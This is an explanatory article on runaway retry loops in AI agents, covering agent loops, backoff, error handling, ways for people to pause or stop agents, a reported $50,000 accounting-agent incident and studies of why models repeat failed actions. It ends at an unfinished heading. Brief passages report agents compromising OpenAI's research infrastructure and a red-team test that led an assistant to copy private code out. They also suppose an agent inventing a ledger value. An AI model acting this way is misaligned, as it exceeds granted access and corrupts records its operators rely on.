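# Runaway retry loops in AI agents, and ways for a person to pause or redirect them

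## How an agent loop runs, fails and can be interrupted

An AI agent is a program that lets a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, take actions as well as write text. The model can read files, run commands and send requests to other computers, and it receives the results. Programmers were the first to use agents widely, and people now also use them for email, customer service and financial work.

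A runaway retry loop begins when one of these actions fails and the agent keeps repeating it unchanged. Every try costs money, and some do damage. A person watching would soon step in, but much of an agent's appeal is that nobody has to watch it.

### The loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works. The software first sends the model a text containing the user's request and some standing instructions. The model outputs either a final reply or a tool call, which is a request for the software to carry out a single action, such as listing the files in a folder. The software performs the action, adds the result to the end of the text and sends everything to the model again. This repeats until the model's response contains no tool call. A run is the whole process from the user's request to the final reply.

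Anthropic's *Agent loop*, a page for developers who build on its Claude models, describes a small code repair in four steps. Claude first calls a tool to run the project's tests, and three fail. It then reads the two relevant files. In the third step it edits one of them and reruns the tests, which all pass. The fourth reply reports the fix in plain text, so the run ends. The surrounding software checks only whether the latest reply contains a tool call, not whether the job is done, so the model's reply determines whether the run continues.

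Developers can add other conditions that end the loop. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, also ends a loop when someone cancels it from outside or when it reaches a limit on steps or tokens (the short chunks of text that models read and write). Anthropic also lets developers cap the number of steps. These limits end the loop whatever the model would have chosen next.

Some newer features start the model again after it has stopped. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* describes one called a "Goal", for which the user states an outcome, such as a page that loads within a set time. When the model finishes a stretch of work, Codex compares the evidence with that outcome and continues if the two do not match and the budget allows. To avoid repeated continuations in which the agent only writes text, Codex suppresses the next continuation if the last one made no tool call. This check would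 miss an agent that keeps sending the same failing request, because each attempt is a tool call. That agent would continue until the budget ran out or something else stopped it.

### Context and compaction

The model's context is the text it receives at each step. GitHub's *The agent loop* describes a similar coding agent, in which the model sees the full history on every call, including all earlier actions and their results. Codex sends the full history too, so the total amount of text sent grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, a run of 100 steps sends about 5 million. Bolin notes that caching lets the server reuse its computation for the unchanged part of the text, so the computation needed to run the model grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

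Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens for one step, and hundreds of tool calls can fill it. Codex therefore compacts the conversation once it passes a set length, replacing the history with a shorter version. According to OpenAI's *Prompting*, a guide for Codex users, compaction summarises the relevant information and discards the rest, and repeating it lets the agent continue over many steps.

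Compaction helps with long tasks, but it also removes an accidental limit on stuck agents, whose runs would otherwise end when the context window filled up. The summary may also omit that a request has already failed nine times, in which case the model treats the tenth try like the first or second.

### When an action fails

In an invented example, an agent has to upload a report to a company's document store. The store expects a field called "file", but the model's request names it "document". The store returns the error "Upload failed" with no reason. The software adds this message to the context and calls the model again. Uploads sometimes fail for temporary reasons, so the model sends the same request, with the same wrong field name, and gets the same error. The loop is working as designed. Each of the model's replies contains a tool call, so the software carries it out, and no part of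 the cycle compares the new request with the last one.

Whether a retry makes sense depends on the kind of error. A transient error may clear without any change to the request, while a persistent error recurs until the request or the circumstances change. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* gives an unavailable weather service as an example of the first and a request that lacks the required "location" as an example of the second. The service may come back if the agent waits, but waiting won't supply the location or correct the field name in the upload.

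The agent can tell the two apart only if the error message contains enough information. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, told Goldman (2026) in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that a system with 95% accuracy on single steps becomes chaotic over twenty. At that accuracy, roughly two runs in three would contain at least one mistake (0.95^20 is about 0.36). This figure doesn't measure how many of those mistakes the agent would repair. The loop helps with repair because the model sees each result before it chooses the next action, but "Upload failed" gives it very little information.

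### Two kinds of retry

"Retry" can mean two mechanisms, both covered in SynapseKit's *Tool Error Handling and Retries*, the manual of a small software library. In the first, ordinary code calls the tool again whenever it returns an error, without running the model in between. The code usually waits longer before each new try, which is called exponential backoff. In the second, the error message goes to the model, which can repeat the call, pick another tool or report the failure.

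Automatic retries suit transient errors. OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, the manual for programs that control Codex, describes a typical case in which a server with too many queued requests rejects new ones with the message "Server overloaded; retry later." OpenAI tells developers to wait longer before each retry and to randomise the delays slightly. Automatic retry code uses few resources and is predictable, but it sends the same request each time, so it cannot fix a wrong field name.

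A retry that the model chooses takes another model step, but it lets the model change the request. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, Claude will retry an invalid request two or three times with corrections, then apologise to the user. AWS's *Reporting an error* similarly advises sending the error text back to Amazon's Nova models so that they can modify the request.

The corrections depend on that text. *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, a proposal to amend the Model Context Protocol (a widely used standard for connecting models to tools), describes what happens without it. In its example, the code editor Cursor tends to fill in 2024 when a user gives only a day and a month. If the explanation of why the date was rejected never reaches the model, Cursor sends the same request three times and the task fails. This is a blind retry, in which the agent repeats a failed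 action without finding out why it failed or changing anything. The proposal recommends passing the explanation to the model.

Three wasted requests are only a nuisance, but retries from the two mechanisms can multiply. In the invented example, if the wrapping code tries each call four times and the model makes the call three times, the document store receives twelve identical uploads, while only three failures appear in the context.

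### How long agents run unattended

How much a stuck loop wastes depends largely on how long it goes unnoticed, and in 2026 it became normal for heavy users to leave agents unattended for long periods. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, describes an OpenAI team that built a product of about a million lines of code without writing any by hand. The team's Codex runs regularly work on a single task for six hours or more, often while the staff are asleep. Outside the AI companies, Holloran (2026), in *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months*, describes a Mac mini that starts an unattended session of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, five times a day. The agent fixes failed builds and writes new features across eight projects, and Holloran reviews the results before merging them.

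By June, the heaviest 1% of Codex users at OpenAI regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent work a day, equivalent to two and a half agents running around the clock, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August its research staff used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every human working day; before June, the agents had worked less in total than the humans. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at list prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000. In November, Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported daily bills of up to $23,000. A few hundred dollars of useless retries would be hard to spot in a bill of that size.

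Most runs are still short. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the median stretch of work in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile was a little over 45 minutes in early January, up from under 25 minutes in late September. These figures come from the very start of the year and cover interactive sessions, where someone has typed a request and may be waiting for the answer. They exclude scheduled jobs like Holloran's. So six-hour runs are routine for some teams but rare as a share of everything people ask agents to do.

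In the six months before September, OpenAI's researchers intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a human four to eight hours. Anthropic found that experienced users let Claude Code act without approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for newcomers, but also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was "slow, hanging, or excessive", which would presumably include retry loops.

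### Four ways to intervene

A person who finds an agent stuck on the upload has four options. A steering message, such as "the field is called file", changes what the agent does next without stopping the run. A pause suspends the run and saves its state so that it can resume. An abort ends the run and discards any unfinished work. A shutdown stops the whole system, including the other agents running on it.

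| Intervention | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Steering message | The run, its context and all work so far | Nothing directly, but it works only if the model acts on it |
| Pause | The run's saved state | Time; files, passwords or prices may change in the meantime |
| Abort | Changes the agent has already made, good or bad | The run and its unfinished work |
| Shutdown | Only what each run had already saved | Every run on the system, including the healthy ones |

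Codex offers the first three as separate commands. OpenAI's manual for controlling programs lists one command that adds a user's message to the work in progress without starting a new turn, and another that cancels that work. After a cancellation, the conversation stays in storage, and a person can reopen it later with its history intact. Cancelling may not stop processes that the agent left running in the background, since there is a separate command for that. It also doesn't recall an email the agent has already sent or delete a file it has already uploaded.

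OpenAI lets only the user or the system pause, resume or clear a Codex Goal, though the model can start one and mark it complete. Interrupting a Goal pauses it without deleting it, and the user can edit the objective before resuming. OpenAI recommends pausing long work before going offline. This kind of pause requires a saved copy of the agent's state, called a checkpoint. Without one, a stopped agent has to start over.

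Shutdown requires the least cooperation from the agent but causes the most disruption for everyone else. In 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, which was a security breach and not a retry loop. OpenAI says it responded on July 20 by temporarily shutting down the container service, the system of isolated compartments in which it trained its models, and later restored it with significant new restrictions. Computing for reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn from trial and reward, fell sharply while teams rebuilt their ways of working. OpenAI also paused this training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. That much disruption may well have been justified for such a breach, but it would be absurd to accept it over one wrong field name in an upload.

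## An accounting agent's 15,000 calls over one bad record, and what backoff cannot fix

A global financial-services company assigned an AI agent to find and resolve mismatches in its accounting ledger. One record held a corrupted null value (the marker databases use for missing data). The agent called a formatting tool to deal with the record, and when the tool failed, the agent kept trying to force a correction. In under an hour it made more than 15,000 calls to other software and ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges. It also had direct read and write access to the company's billing databases, and the loop disrupted live transactions.

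These details come from Churchill (2026), *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, a post for Workloft, a firm that runs its own agents. Churchill attributes them to *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's security-investigation business, based on its own fieldwork. Pogorelec (2026), *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, covered the report for the news site Help Net Security. Churchill says the post adds no name or figure to those already published, and the company is still anonymous. Readers can trace the story to professional investigators, which they can't do for most stories of this kind, but outsiders can't check it against the company's logs or invoices.

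The numbers are also hard to explain with a simple agent loop. Fifteen thousand calls in an hour is more than four a second. In such a loop, the model waits for each result before choosing its next step, and a large model usually needs several seconds per step. Either the agent made many calls in parallel, or ordinary code between the model and the paid service multiplied each request. The price of about $3.33 a call is odd too. At an illustrative $5 per million input tokens, $3.33 would buy about 667,000 tokens, so each call either carried an enormous amount of text or went to some other costly service. Churchill describes the loop as recursive, which could mean that the agent started more copies of itself, but gives no more detail.

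Much of Mandiant's report concerns attackers. In one test that Pogorelec recounts, Mandiant's staff persuaded a company's AI assistant to copy private code to an outside account. Nobody attacked the accounting agent, and Churchill concludes that no amount of adversarial testing would have caught the fault. That may be true of tests that imitate attackers, but software is also routinely tested on records with missing values, and such a test might well have exposed this loop before the agent reached a live ledger.

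In Churchill's view, the agent treated the tool's failure as a reason to try harder, when it should have stopped and handed the record to a person. Programmers usually try a milder remedy first, which is to make the software wait between tries.

### What backoff is for

Exponential backoff sets the wait before each retry with a short formula:

delay = min(cap, base × 2^n)

Here n is the number of retries so far, base is the first wait, and cap is the longest wait the programmer allows. With a base of 4 seconds and a cap of 128, the waits are 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 seconds, and every later wait is also 128 seconds.

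The formula addresses overload. Suppose a server can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 900. It goes down for five seconds, and 4,500 requests fail. If every failed client tries again once a second, the server comes back to 5,400 requests a second. Suppose rejecting a request takes a tenth of the work of answering one. The server can then answer only about 511 requests a second while rejecting the rest. Since 900 new ones arrive every second, the backlog keeps growing even though the original fault is gone.

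If the clients instead wait about 32 seconds between tries, the 4,500 old requests come back at about 140 a second, on top of the 900 new ones. The server can answer about 995 a second, enough to cover the new requests and clear the backlog in under a minute, so the clients get their answers sooner by retrying less often.

Backoff alone can leave clients retrying at the same time. If a thousand requests fail at once and every client waits exactly four seconds, all thousand retries arrive together. Programmers therefore add jitter, a random change to each wait. In one common version, each client waits a random time between zero and the computed delay, which would spread the thousand retries over four seconds, at about 250 a second.

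Exponential backoff is decades older than AI agents. On early Ethernet networks, computers shared one cable, and two machines that transmitted at once garbled each other's data. Each then waited a random time before trying again, and the range of possible waits doubled with every collision up to the tenth. After sixteen failed attempts, the hardware stopped retrying and reported an error.

In all these cases the request is fine, but it fails because too many others are competing for the same server or cable. Waiting helps because the competition eases. A corrupted ledger record stays corrupted however long the agent waits, so retrying later doesn't help.

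### One night with a persistent error

Suppose an agent's software meets a persistent error at the start of an eight-hour night. It waits 4 seconds before the first retry, doubles the wait after each failure, and has no limit on the number of tries. If the requests themselves take almost no time, the software makes six attempts in the first 124 seconds. If each wait is capped at 128 seconds, it makes another 224 attempts during the rest of the night, for a total of 230. Without a cap, it makes only 13 attempts, but every attempt fails in both cases.

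Removing the cap looks like the better choice here, but it can delay recovery when the error is transient. The thirteenth attempt comes about 4 hours and 33 minutes into the night, and the fourteenth more than nine hours in. If the server recovered just after the thirteenth, the software would sit idle for another four and a half hours. A cap of 128 seconds limits that delay to about two minutes. Programmers accept the extra attempts that come with a cap because they expect most faults to clear.

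With the same waits and cap, backoff would still have limited the accounting agent to 33 attempts in an hour. At $3.33 each, those would have cost the company about $110 instead of $50,000, and a full night would have cost about $770. The waits would also have given a person more time to notice the error. But they would not have fixed the record, so the loop would still have been running in the morning.

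Those savings also depend on the software keeping track of how long it has already waited. Suppose the code around a tool makes four attempts, with waits of 4, 8 and 16 seconds between them, and then returns the error to the model. Four seconds later, the model requests the same action again. The retry code treats this as a new request and starts the waits again at four seconds. Each round lasts 32 seconds, so an eight-hour night would produce 900 rounds and 3,600 requests, compared with 230 requests if the count had carried over between rounds.

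By default, the agent toolkit Strands Agents makes up to six attempts when a model provider throttles a request, meaning that the provider rejects it because too many have arrived. With a first wait of 4 seconds that doubles each time, six attempts would take a little over two minutes. This limit applies only to requests to the model. If the model receives an error from a tool and chooses to call the tool again, the limit doesn't apply, because the request to the model succeeded. A developer could read "six attempts" in the settings and wrongly assume that no failing action can run more than six times.

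### Which errors deserve another try

A better rule is to check the kind of error first. Web services report errors with three-digit codes, which already separate many failures that waiting may fix from those it won't.

| Error | What it usually means | What the software should do |
|---|---|---|
| 429 or 503 | Too many requests, or a service that is temporarily unavailable | Wait, then send the same request |
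| 400 or 422 | An invalid request | Change the request before sending it again |
| 401 or 403 | Missing login details or permission | Stop and ask someone who can grant access |
| 404 | Nothing exists at that address | Check the address; do not repeat it unchanged |
| Timeout | No answer arrived in time | Find out whether the action took effect, then decide |
| 500 | An unexplained fault inside the service | Retry a few times, then stop |

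The codes are not always reliable. Some services return 429 both when a client sends requests too quickly and when its account has run out of credit. Waiting a minute fixes the first problem, but the second lasts until someone pays. The error message often identifies the problem, but software that reads only the code can keep retrying all night without alerting anyone that a payment is due.

If an agent asks a bank to pay an invoice and the request times out, the bank may never have received it, or it may have made the payment but the reply was lost. Sending the request again could therefore pay the invoice twice. Many payment services let the client attach a unique identifier, called an idempotency key, to each request. If the same key arrives twice, the service returns the earlier result instead of paying again. This prevents a double payment only if the retry carries the original key,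 and an agent that writes a new request may also generate a new key.

The formatting tool in the accounting case presumably belongs in the last row of the table, with the unexplained errors, unless its error message identified the null value. When an error is unexplained, the number of failures is evidence about the cause.

### When to give up

Take 100 unexplained errors, and assume that 20 are persistent and 80 are transient. Assume also that each retry clears half of the transient errors that remain. After one retry, 40 transient errors are left, then 20, then 10. All 20 persistent errors are still there. After three failed retries, then, 20 of the 30 remaining errors are persistent, or 67%. After five, the figure is 89%. In general, after k failed retries:

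P(persistent) = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5^k)

The chance that the next retry works is half the chance that the error is transient.

| Failed retries so far | Chance that the error is persistent | Chance that the next retry works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 40% |
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 67% | 17% |
| 4 | 80% | 10% |
| 5 | 89% | 6% |
| 10 | 99.6% | 0.2% |

When an agent should stop retrying depends on how much a retry costs and how much a success would save. Suppose a person could fix the ledger record for $30 of working time, and each retry costs $3.33, as in the accounting incident. After three failed retries, another has a 17% chance of saving $30, which is worth about $5, so it is still reasonable to try. After four, the expected saving is $3, less than the price of the call, so the agent should stop. If a retry cost only one cent, the same calculation would allow thirteen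 failures before stopping, and no plausible price would justify thousands.

The 20% and the one-half are made up, and a real team would need to estimate them from its own logs. Changing the 20% has little effect on the result. If only 5% of errors were persistent, it would take roughly two more failures to reach the same level of suspicion. A clear error message matters far more, because "required field missing" makes a persistent error almost certain before any retry.

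A more serious weakness is the assumption that retries are independent. If a server is down for ten minutes, five retries in five seconds will all fail for the same reason, and the agent learns little more from them than from one. With backoff, five retries with doubling waits cover a little over two minutes, which gives the agent much better evidence of whether the fault will pass. That evidence is useful only if something in the loop counts the failures and acts on the count.

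An accounting agent could set aside a bad record and reconcile the rest of the ledger overnight. Programs that process long queues of messages have a well-established way to do this with what engineers call a poison message, one that fails on every attempt to process it. After a set number of failures, the software moves the message to a separate list for a person to inspect and continues with the next. Workloft requires every job on its board to end as "shipped", "blocked" or "killed", according to Churchill, so an agent that cannot finish has a legitimate way to report it.

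This matters even more when the agent can "fix" the problem. The accounting agent could write to the billing databases, so it might have got past the formatting error by inventing the missing value. That would have ended the loop but left a false entry in the company's books, which is arguably worse than an obvious failure. Churchill recommends letting such an agent propose corrections while a person or a second check applies them. This would not have stopped the wasted calls, but it would have kept the loop away from live transactions.

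### Retries on top of retries

A limit on tries works only if it covers the whole system. In the document store example, two kinds of retry turned three failures in the model's context into twelve uploads. Larger systems may retry at more layers, such as a network library, the code around the tool, and a gateway that forwards traffic to outside services. If these make up to five, four and three attempts, one decision by the model can produce 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 identical requests. The total can rise to 180 if the model tries three times, and to 540 if a scheduler also starts a failed job up to three times.

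Each of these settings looks modest to the programmer who chose it. No layer loops endlessly, and the model receives only three errors per job. But the service at the far end receives 540 requests for one fault, and if overload caused the fault, the extra requests help prolong it.

This kind of multiplication could explain how fast the accounting loop ran. If each model decision led to 60 calls, 15,000 calls would take 250 decisions, or one about every 14 seconds, which is an ordinary pace for an agent. Nothing published shows that this happened, and parallel calls would explain the numbers equally well.

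The usual fix is to let only one layer retry, and to have it mark the error as final when it gives up so that the layers above do not start again. This is normally the layer closest to the failing service, which has the most information about the error, or the model when the request itself has to change. The two still need to share a count of attempts, or the model can treat an error as a first failure when the lower layer has already tried the request five times.

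### The price of remembering each failure

Retries that pass through the model also become more expensive as they accumulate, because the software sends the whole context again at every step. Suppose the context starts at 20,000 tokens, and each failure adds 1,000 for the request, the error and the model's comments. Over 200 tries, the model receives

200 × 20,000 + 1,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 199) = 23.9 million input tokens.

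If the context had stayed at 20,000 tokens, the total would have been 4 million tokens. More than four fifths of the text is therefore the record of earlier failures, sent repeatedly. At the illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, the 200 tries cost about $120 without caching.

By the same calculation, token use depends heavily on whether ordinary code or the model handles the retries. The 230 attempts on the night with capped waits add nothing to the context if ordinary code makes them without running the model. If the model handles each one, they use about 31 million input tokens, compared with 338,000 for the 13 attempts on the night with uncapped waits. The 900 rounds in which the waits kept restarting would use about 423 million tokens, or $2,100, though the context would by then have passed 900,000 tokens and most systems would have compacted it long before.

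Compaction keeps the price down but may delete the count of failures. The accounting agent probably did not keep all its failures in one context, because at 1,000 tokens each, 15,000 failures would have filled 15 million tokens, far more than an ordinary context window can hold. Something must have shortened the history or kept most of the calls out of it, so the full count may never have been in the model's context. A counter in ordinary code, outside the context, adds almost nothing to the price, and compaction cannot erase it.

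### Other stories about runaway agents

Most other cautionary stories about looping agents are weaker evidence than the accounting case. In a popular one, agents run for eleven days at a cost of $47,000, but the story lacks a first-hand source solid enough to support those figures. They are possible, though a plausible bill is easy to invent. The cost comes to about $178 an hour, which would pay for about 36 million input tokens an hour at $5 per million. An agent with 200,000 tokens of context would use that many by taking a step every 20 seconds.

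A story from July 2025 about Claude Code calling itself recursively has the same weakness. Its mechanism would also differ from a retry loop. If an agent starts two copies of itself and each copy starts two more, the tenth round contains 1,024 agents, even if no agent repeats an action. A limit on how often one agent may retry would not prevent that. The story is a reasonable prompt to check whether agents can start other agents without limit, but a poor basis for estimating how often this happens or what it costs.

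The nine-day loop in the research paper *Agents of Chaos* (2026) is far better documented. According to the paper, a user kept prompting the agents, though retellings can make it sound as if they continued by themselves. A loop that needs a person to keep it going is a different problem from one that continues because nobody is there. The user could have ended this one by no longer writing, so its length partly reflects how long the user stayed interested. The case does show that agents may not recognise a pointless exchange while a user encourages it.

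Some large bills that look like the result of runaway loops have another cause. InfoQ (2026) describes an agent working on DN42, a hobbyist computer network, that ran up a cloud bill by renting oversized servers. A retry limit would not have helped, since the expensive requests succeeded. InfoQ recommends giving each agent its own cloud account, so that administrators can block large servers or unneeded models for that agent without affecting anyone else. It also recommends alerts triggered by the agent's actions, because budget-based controls take effect only at "invoice time". Churchill makes the same complaint about spending dashboards. In the accounting case, the $50,000 was gone in less than an hour, so even a daily cost report would have arrived too late.

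## Experiments on why models repeat an action that has just failed

A counter in ordinary code can end a retry loop, but it seems odd that an agent should need one, since by the fourth attempt the model has three failures in its context. Several groups of researchers have measured how often models repeat a failed action anyway, and have tried to find out why. Newer models have since replaced most of the ones they tested, so the rates below are not estimates for the agents people use now, though the explanations may still apply.

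### One more decision after three failures

In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected loops from agents working on WebArena, a set of simulated websites. They ran models including GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-72B, searched the records for repeated actions, and checked by hand that the agent, not the website, was at fault. When an agent had taken the same useless action three times, they saved its history up to that point. They also saved some histories up to the sixth repetition to cover more extreme cases. They then gave the saved histories to 13 models and asked each for the next action.

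In one history, the agent is looking for an order dated 19 April 2023 and repeatedly clicks a link numbered 1492, which does not exist. It first says it wants page 2 of the orders, then page 1, then page 2 again, but it clicks the same link each time. In one continuation, the agent said it needed to check page 1 and clicked 1492 once more. In another, it noted that the clicks had achieved nothing and tried link 1488.

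A separate model, o4-mini, graded the answers. An answer scored 0 if it repeated the action without any sign of noticing. A different action scored 2 if the tested model's reasoning mentioned the repetition and 1 if it did not, since the change might have been luck. The first column below shows the published share of zeros. The other two are calculated from the published average scores, assuming that a score of 1 counted as half marks.

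| Model | Repeated the action | Changed it without mentioning the repetition | Changed it and mentioned the repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 3% | 38% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.8% | 6% | 50% |
| GPT-4o mini | 43.5% | 12% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 41.7% | 23% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 35.1% | 11% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.8% | 2% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 34.5% | 17% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.3% | 7% | 59% |
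| Qwen2.5 32B | 33.0% | 11% | 56% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 32.5% | 10% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 31.2% | 11% | 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.7% | 5% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 21.3% | 20% | 59% |

Most models repeated the failed action about a third of the time or more. Larger and newer models were not reliably better, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Differences of a few points mean little, because o4-mini agreed with human graders only about 76% of the time in a sample from the whole benchmark. The two DeepSeek rows are incomplete because some histories did not fit into those models' context windows.

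Rates like these would normally produce short loops. If GPT-4o had a 34.5% chance of repeating an action at every step, the chance of five more repeats in a row would be about 0.5% (0.345^5). Even for Llama 3.1 70B, it would be 7%. Yet an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro in the AI Village, a public experiment with agents, was stuck for weeks. Either the chance of another repeat grows with each failure, or some situations make it very high from the start. The histories with six repetitions might show which, but the main results average them with the others into one rate per model. The rates also don't measure how often loops begin, because the researchers chose histories that already contained one.

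The grading scheme has no category for a model that notices the loop and continues anyway. In the next experiment, that happened often.

### Going in circles on Wikipedia

*LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues, 2026) tests models on a game of following links from one Wikipedia page to another, such as from "Banana" to "Ferrari". At each step, the model receives the titles of the current and target pages, a list of the pages visited so far and up to 50 links, and it picks one link. It has 30 steps in total. The shortest route is three or four links in the easy games, five or six in the medium ones and seven or eight in the hard ones.

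A game contains a loop if the model visits any page more than once. The recovery rate is the share of games with loops that the model still wins. This definition of a loop is broader than repeating a failed action, because every link works and going back can be a sensible way out of a dead end.

Gemini 3 Pro looped in 13% of easy games and recovered in 62% of those, but it looped in 86% of hard games and recovered in 10% of those. Claude Opus 4.5 looped in 92% of hard games and recovered in 12% of those, the highest recovery rate on hard games. The study's main text gives this rate as 1%, but only the 12% in its appendix fits the model's overall success rate of 18%. Most other models hardly ever recovered on hard games. GPT-5 Nano's most-visited page had an average of 7.1 visits per game.

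Recovering from loops seems to be partly a separate skill from avoiding them. On medium games, Kimi K2 and Llama 3.3 70B both looped 73% of the time, but Kimi K2 recovered from 29% of its loops, while Llama recovered from only 17%.

Across models, each extra percentage point of looping went with about one point less success. This is not strong evidence that loops cause failure, because it follows almost directly from how the game works. A player who never visits a page twice nearly always arrives within 30 steps, so most losses involve a loop. Gemini 3 Pro's 95% success rate on easy games matches what one gets by counting as wins all of the 87% of games without a loop and 62% of the 13% with one (87% + 0.13 × 62% ≈ 95%).

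Ziomek and colleagues read the models' written reasoning in 18 games each by Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Nearly two thirds of the games contained loops. In almost all of the games with loops, the model wrote that it had been to a page before, but it often kept alternating between neighbouring pages. In one game, Gemini 3 went from "Parthenon" to "Athens" at step 9 and again at step 15, with nearly the same argument both times. At step 26 it wrote that it was in a loop, chose "Ephesus" instead and won. In another game, it spent most of steps 8 to 30 moving between the pages for Bawal and Rewari, two places in India.

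So a model that notices it is in a loop still needs a better idea of where to go to get out, which is harder to find when the target is eight links away. General weakness at the game is not the reason models get stuck, since Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 won every game in a set of public daily puzzles, while human players won 98.5%. Those puzzles were easier than even the easy games in the benchmark.

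### Fewer loops with worse information

In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, Zenkri and Brock (2026) tested OpenAI's o1 on a mechanical puzzle with four moving parts that can block one another. The model had 20 moves to free one particular part and had to work out the hidden dependencies by trial and error. It chose the moves, and a robot arm carried them out. It misjudged the outcome of about 22% of its moves when it received camera images and about 5% when it received an exact written description of the puzzle's state. It solved eight of ten puzzles either way, but it needed 11 moves to reach that rate with the images and 15 with the exact description.

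Ten trials per condition is very few, so the researchers then ran a simulation with GPT-4o as the player. They reported the opposite of the true outcome for a chosen share of moves, from 0% to 60%, and ran 30 trials at each level. GPT-4o solved 23% of the puzzles when all the reports were accurate and about 66% when 40% of them were false. Its success rate fell again when the share of false reports rose above 40%.

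They also counted loops, defined as any sequence of three or more moves that occurs at least twice in a trial. About 80% of trials contained a loop when the reports were accurate, and this share was about 26% lower when 40% of the reports were false. Loops and success had a correlation of r = -0.69, so differences in looping statistically account for about half of the variation in success (r² ≈ 0.48).

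The researchers set the level of noise and kept the puzzle the same, so the noise did cause the extra successes in the simulation. But they only observed the loops, so it is unclear whether the loops caused failures. An unsolved puzzle runs for all 20 moves, which leaves more room for a repeated sequence than a puzzle solved in six, so failure could just as easily produce loops. Misunderstanding the puzzle could also cause both the loops and the failures. Or the noise may have helped in some other way, for instance because a false report led GPT-4o to try a part it would otherwise have ignored.

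A better test would prevent repetition directly, keep the reports accurate and measure whether success rises. Gumaan (2026) ran a similar test in *Feedback That Backfires*, using Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on 24 simulated office tasks. Software prevented the model from writing a call that had already failed. Exact repeats fell from 31% to 8% of failed actions, but the model still solved 42% of the tasks, as before. In one task, it kept the faulty call and added pieces of the error message to the end. This model repeated itself because it couldn't come up with a better action. A stronger model might use the saved steps more effectively.

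### Does the model copy its own failed call?

Language models tend to continue patterns in their context, so a failed call might become more likely just because it is there. Gumaan tested this on six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. For each test item, he chose one wrong call and measured how likely the model was to write that same call before and after the context showed it failing. Among four candidate calls, the average probability of choosing the failed one rose from 6% to 54%.

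To separate the effect of the call from the effect of the error message, Gumaan replaced the error with a neutral acknowledgement, such as "Call recorded." The change in the failed call's log-probability then splits into two parts:

total change = effect of the call being in the context + effect of marking it as failed

For the largest model, SmolLM2-1.7B, the failed call's likelihood rose by 13.9 natural-log units, 11.7 from the presence of the call and 2.2 from the error message, which should have made the call much less likely. Across the models, the presence of the call accounted for 83% of the total. In a second test, on repairing short programs, the error messages made the models slightly less likely to repeat the faulty code, but this effect was far too weak to outweigh the copying.

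The effect also grew with repetition. A second failure of the same call raised its log-probability by a further 3.3, and with three failures the increase was 4.0. This would help explain how a short loop becomes a long one. Instructing the model not to repeat failed calls did not measurably change the probability of the call.

*Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) applied the same measure to larger open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and found a different result. On average, the record of a failure made the failed call less likely, by a factor of roughly 1.6 for each token of the call, though it made the call more likely in about 12% of cases.

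One of the models tested, Llama 3.1 8B, did the opposite of what copying predicts. It almost never stopped after a single error it couldn't fix, such as a denied permission, but it stopped in 41 of 60 cases with two of its own failures in the context, and in 58 of 60 with three. Copying therefore explains repetition well in tiny models, but only some of it in larger ones. Neither experiment covers the big commercial models that run most agents. Even 12% would be a lot of cases for an agent that makes hundreds of calls.

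### The cause of the first mistake is still there

A simpler explanation is that the model repeats the wrong action for the same reason it chose it the first time. Gumaan tried deleting each failed attempt from the context, so that the model had nothing to copy. Exact repeats rose from 31% to 80% of failed actions. The software always took the model's most likely next token, so an identical context produced an identical call. Random variation in the output would weaken this effect, but the model would still start from the same misunderstanding.

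Deleting the record of a failure can make a model less likely to stop, even if a note about the failure remains. Woo and colleagues removed the failed call and its error, and described both in a note attached to the user's request. After errors it could not fix, Llama 3.3 70B stopped in 95% of cases with the original record in place, but in only 2% with the note. The other model families stopped reliably in both versions, so the effect may be specific to Llama. Compaction also replaces original records with a summary, so it could cause the same problem.

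The Wikipedia game fits this explanation too. At each step, the model receives a new prompt with the titles of the pages it has visited but none of its earlier reasoning. When Gemini 3 arrived at "Parthenon" again, it had the same target and much the same links, and it produced the same argument for choosing "Athens".

In other cases, the agent makes a wrong assumption that makes each new attempt look reasonable. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) describes a test in which a file-search tool stopped working partway through a task and began to return empty results. Qwen 3.6 27B took this to mean that the file had a different name. It called the tool from step 3 to step 7, each time with a new guess, such as a numeric suffix. This would have been a sensible way to search if the tool had still worked. This is only one episode, but software that looks for identical calls could miss this kind of loop.

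### Do earlier errors lead to new ones?

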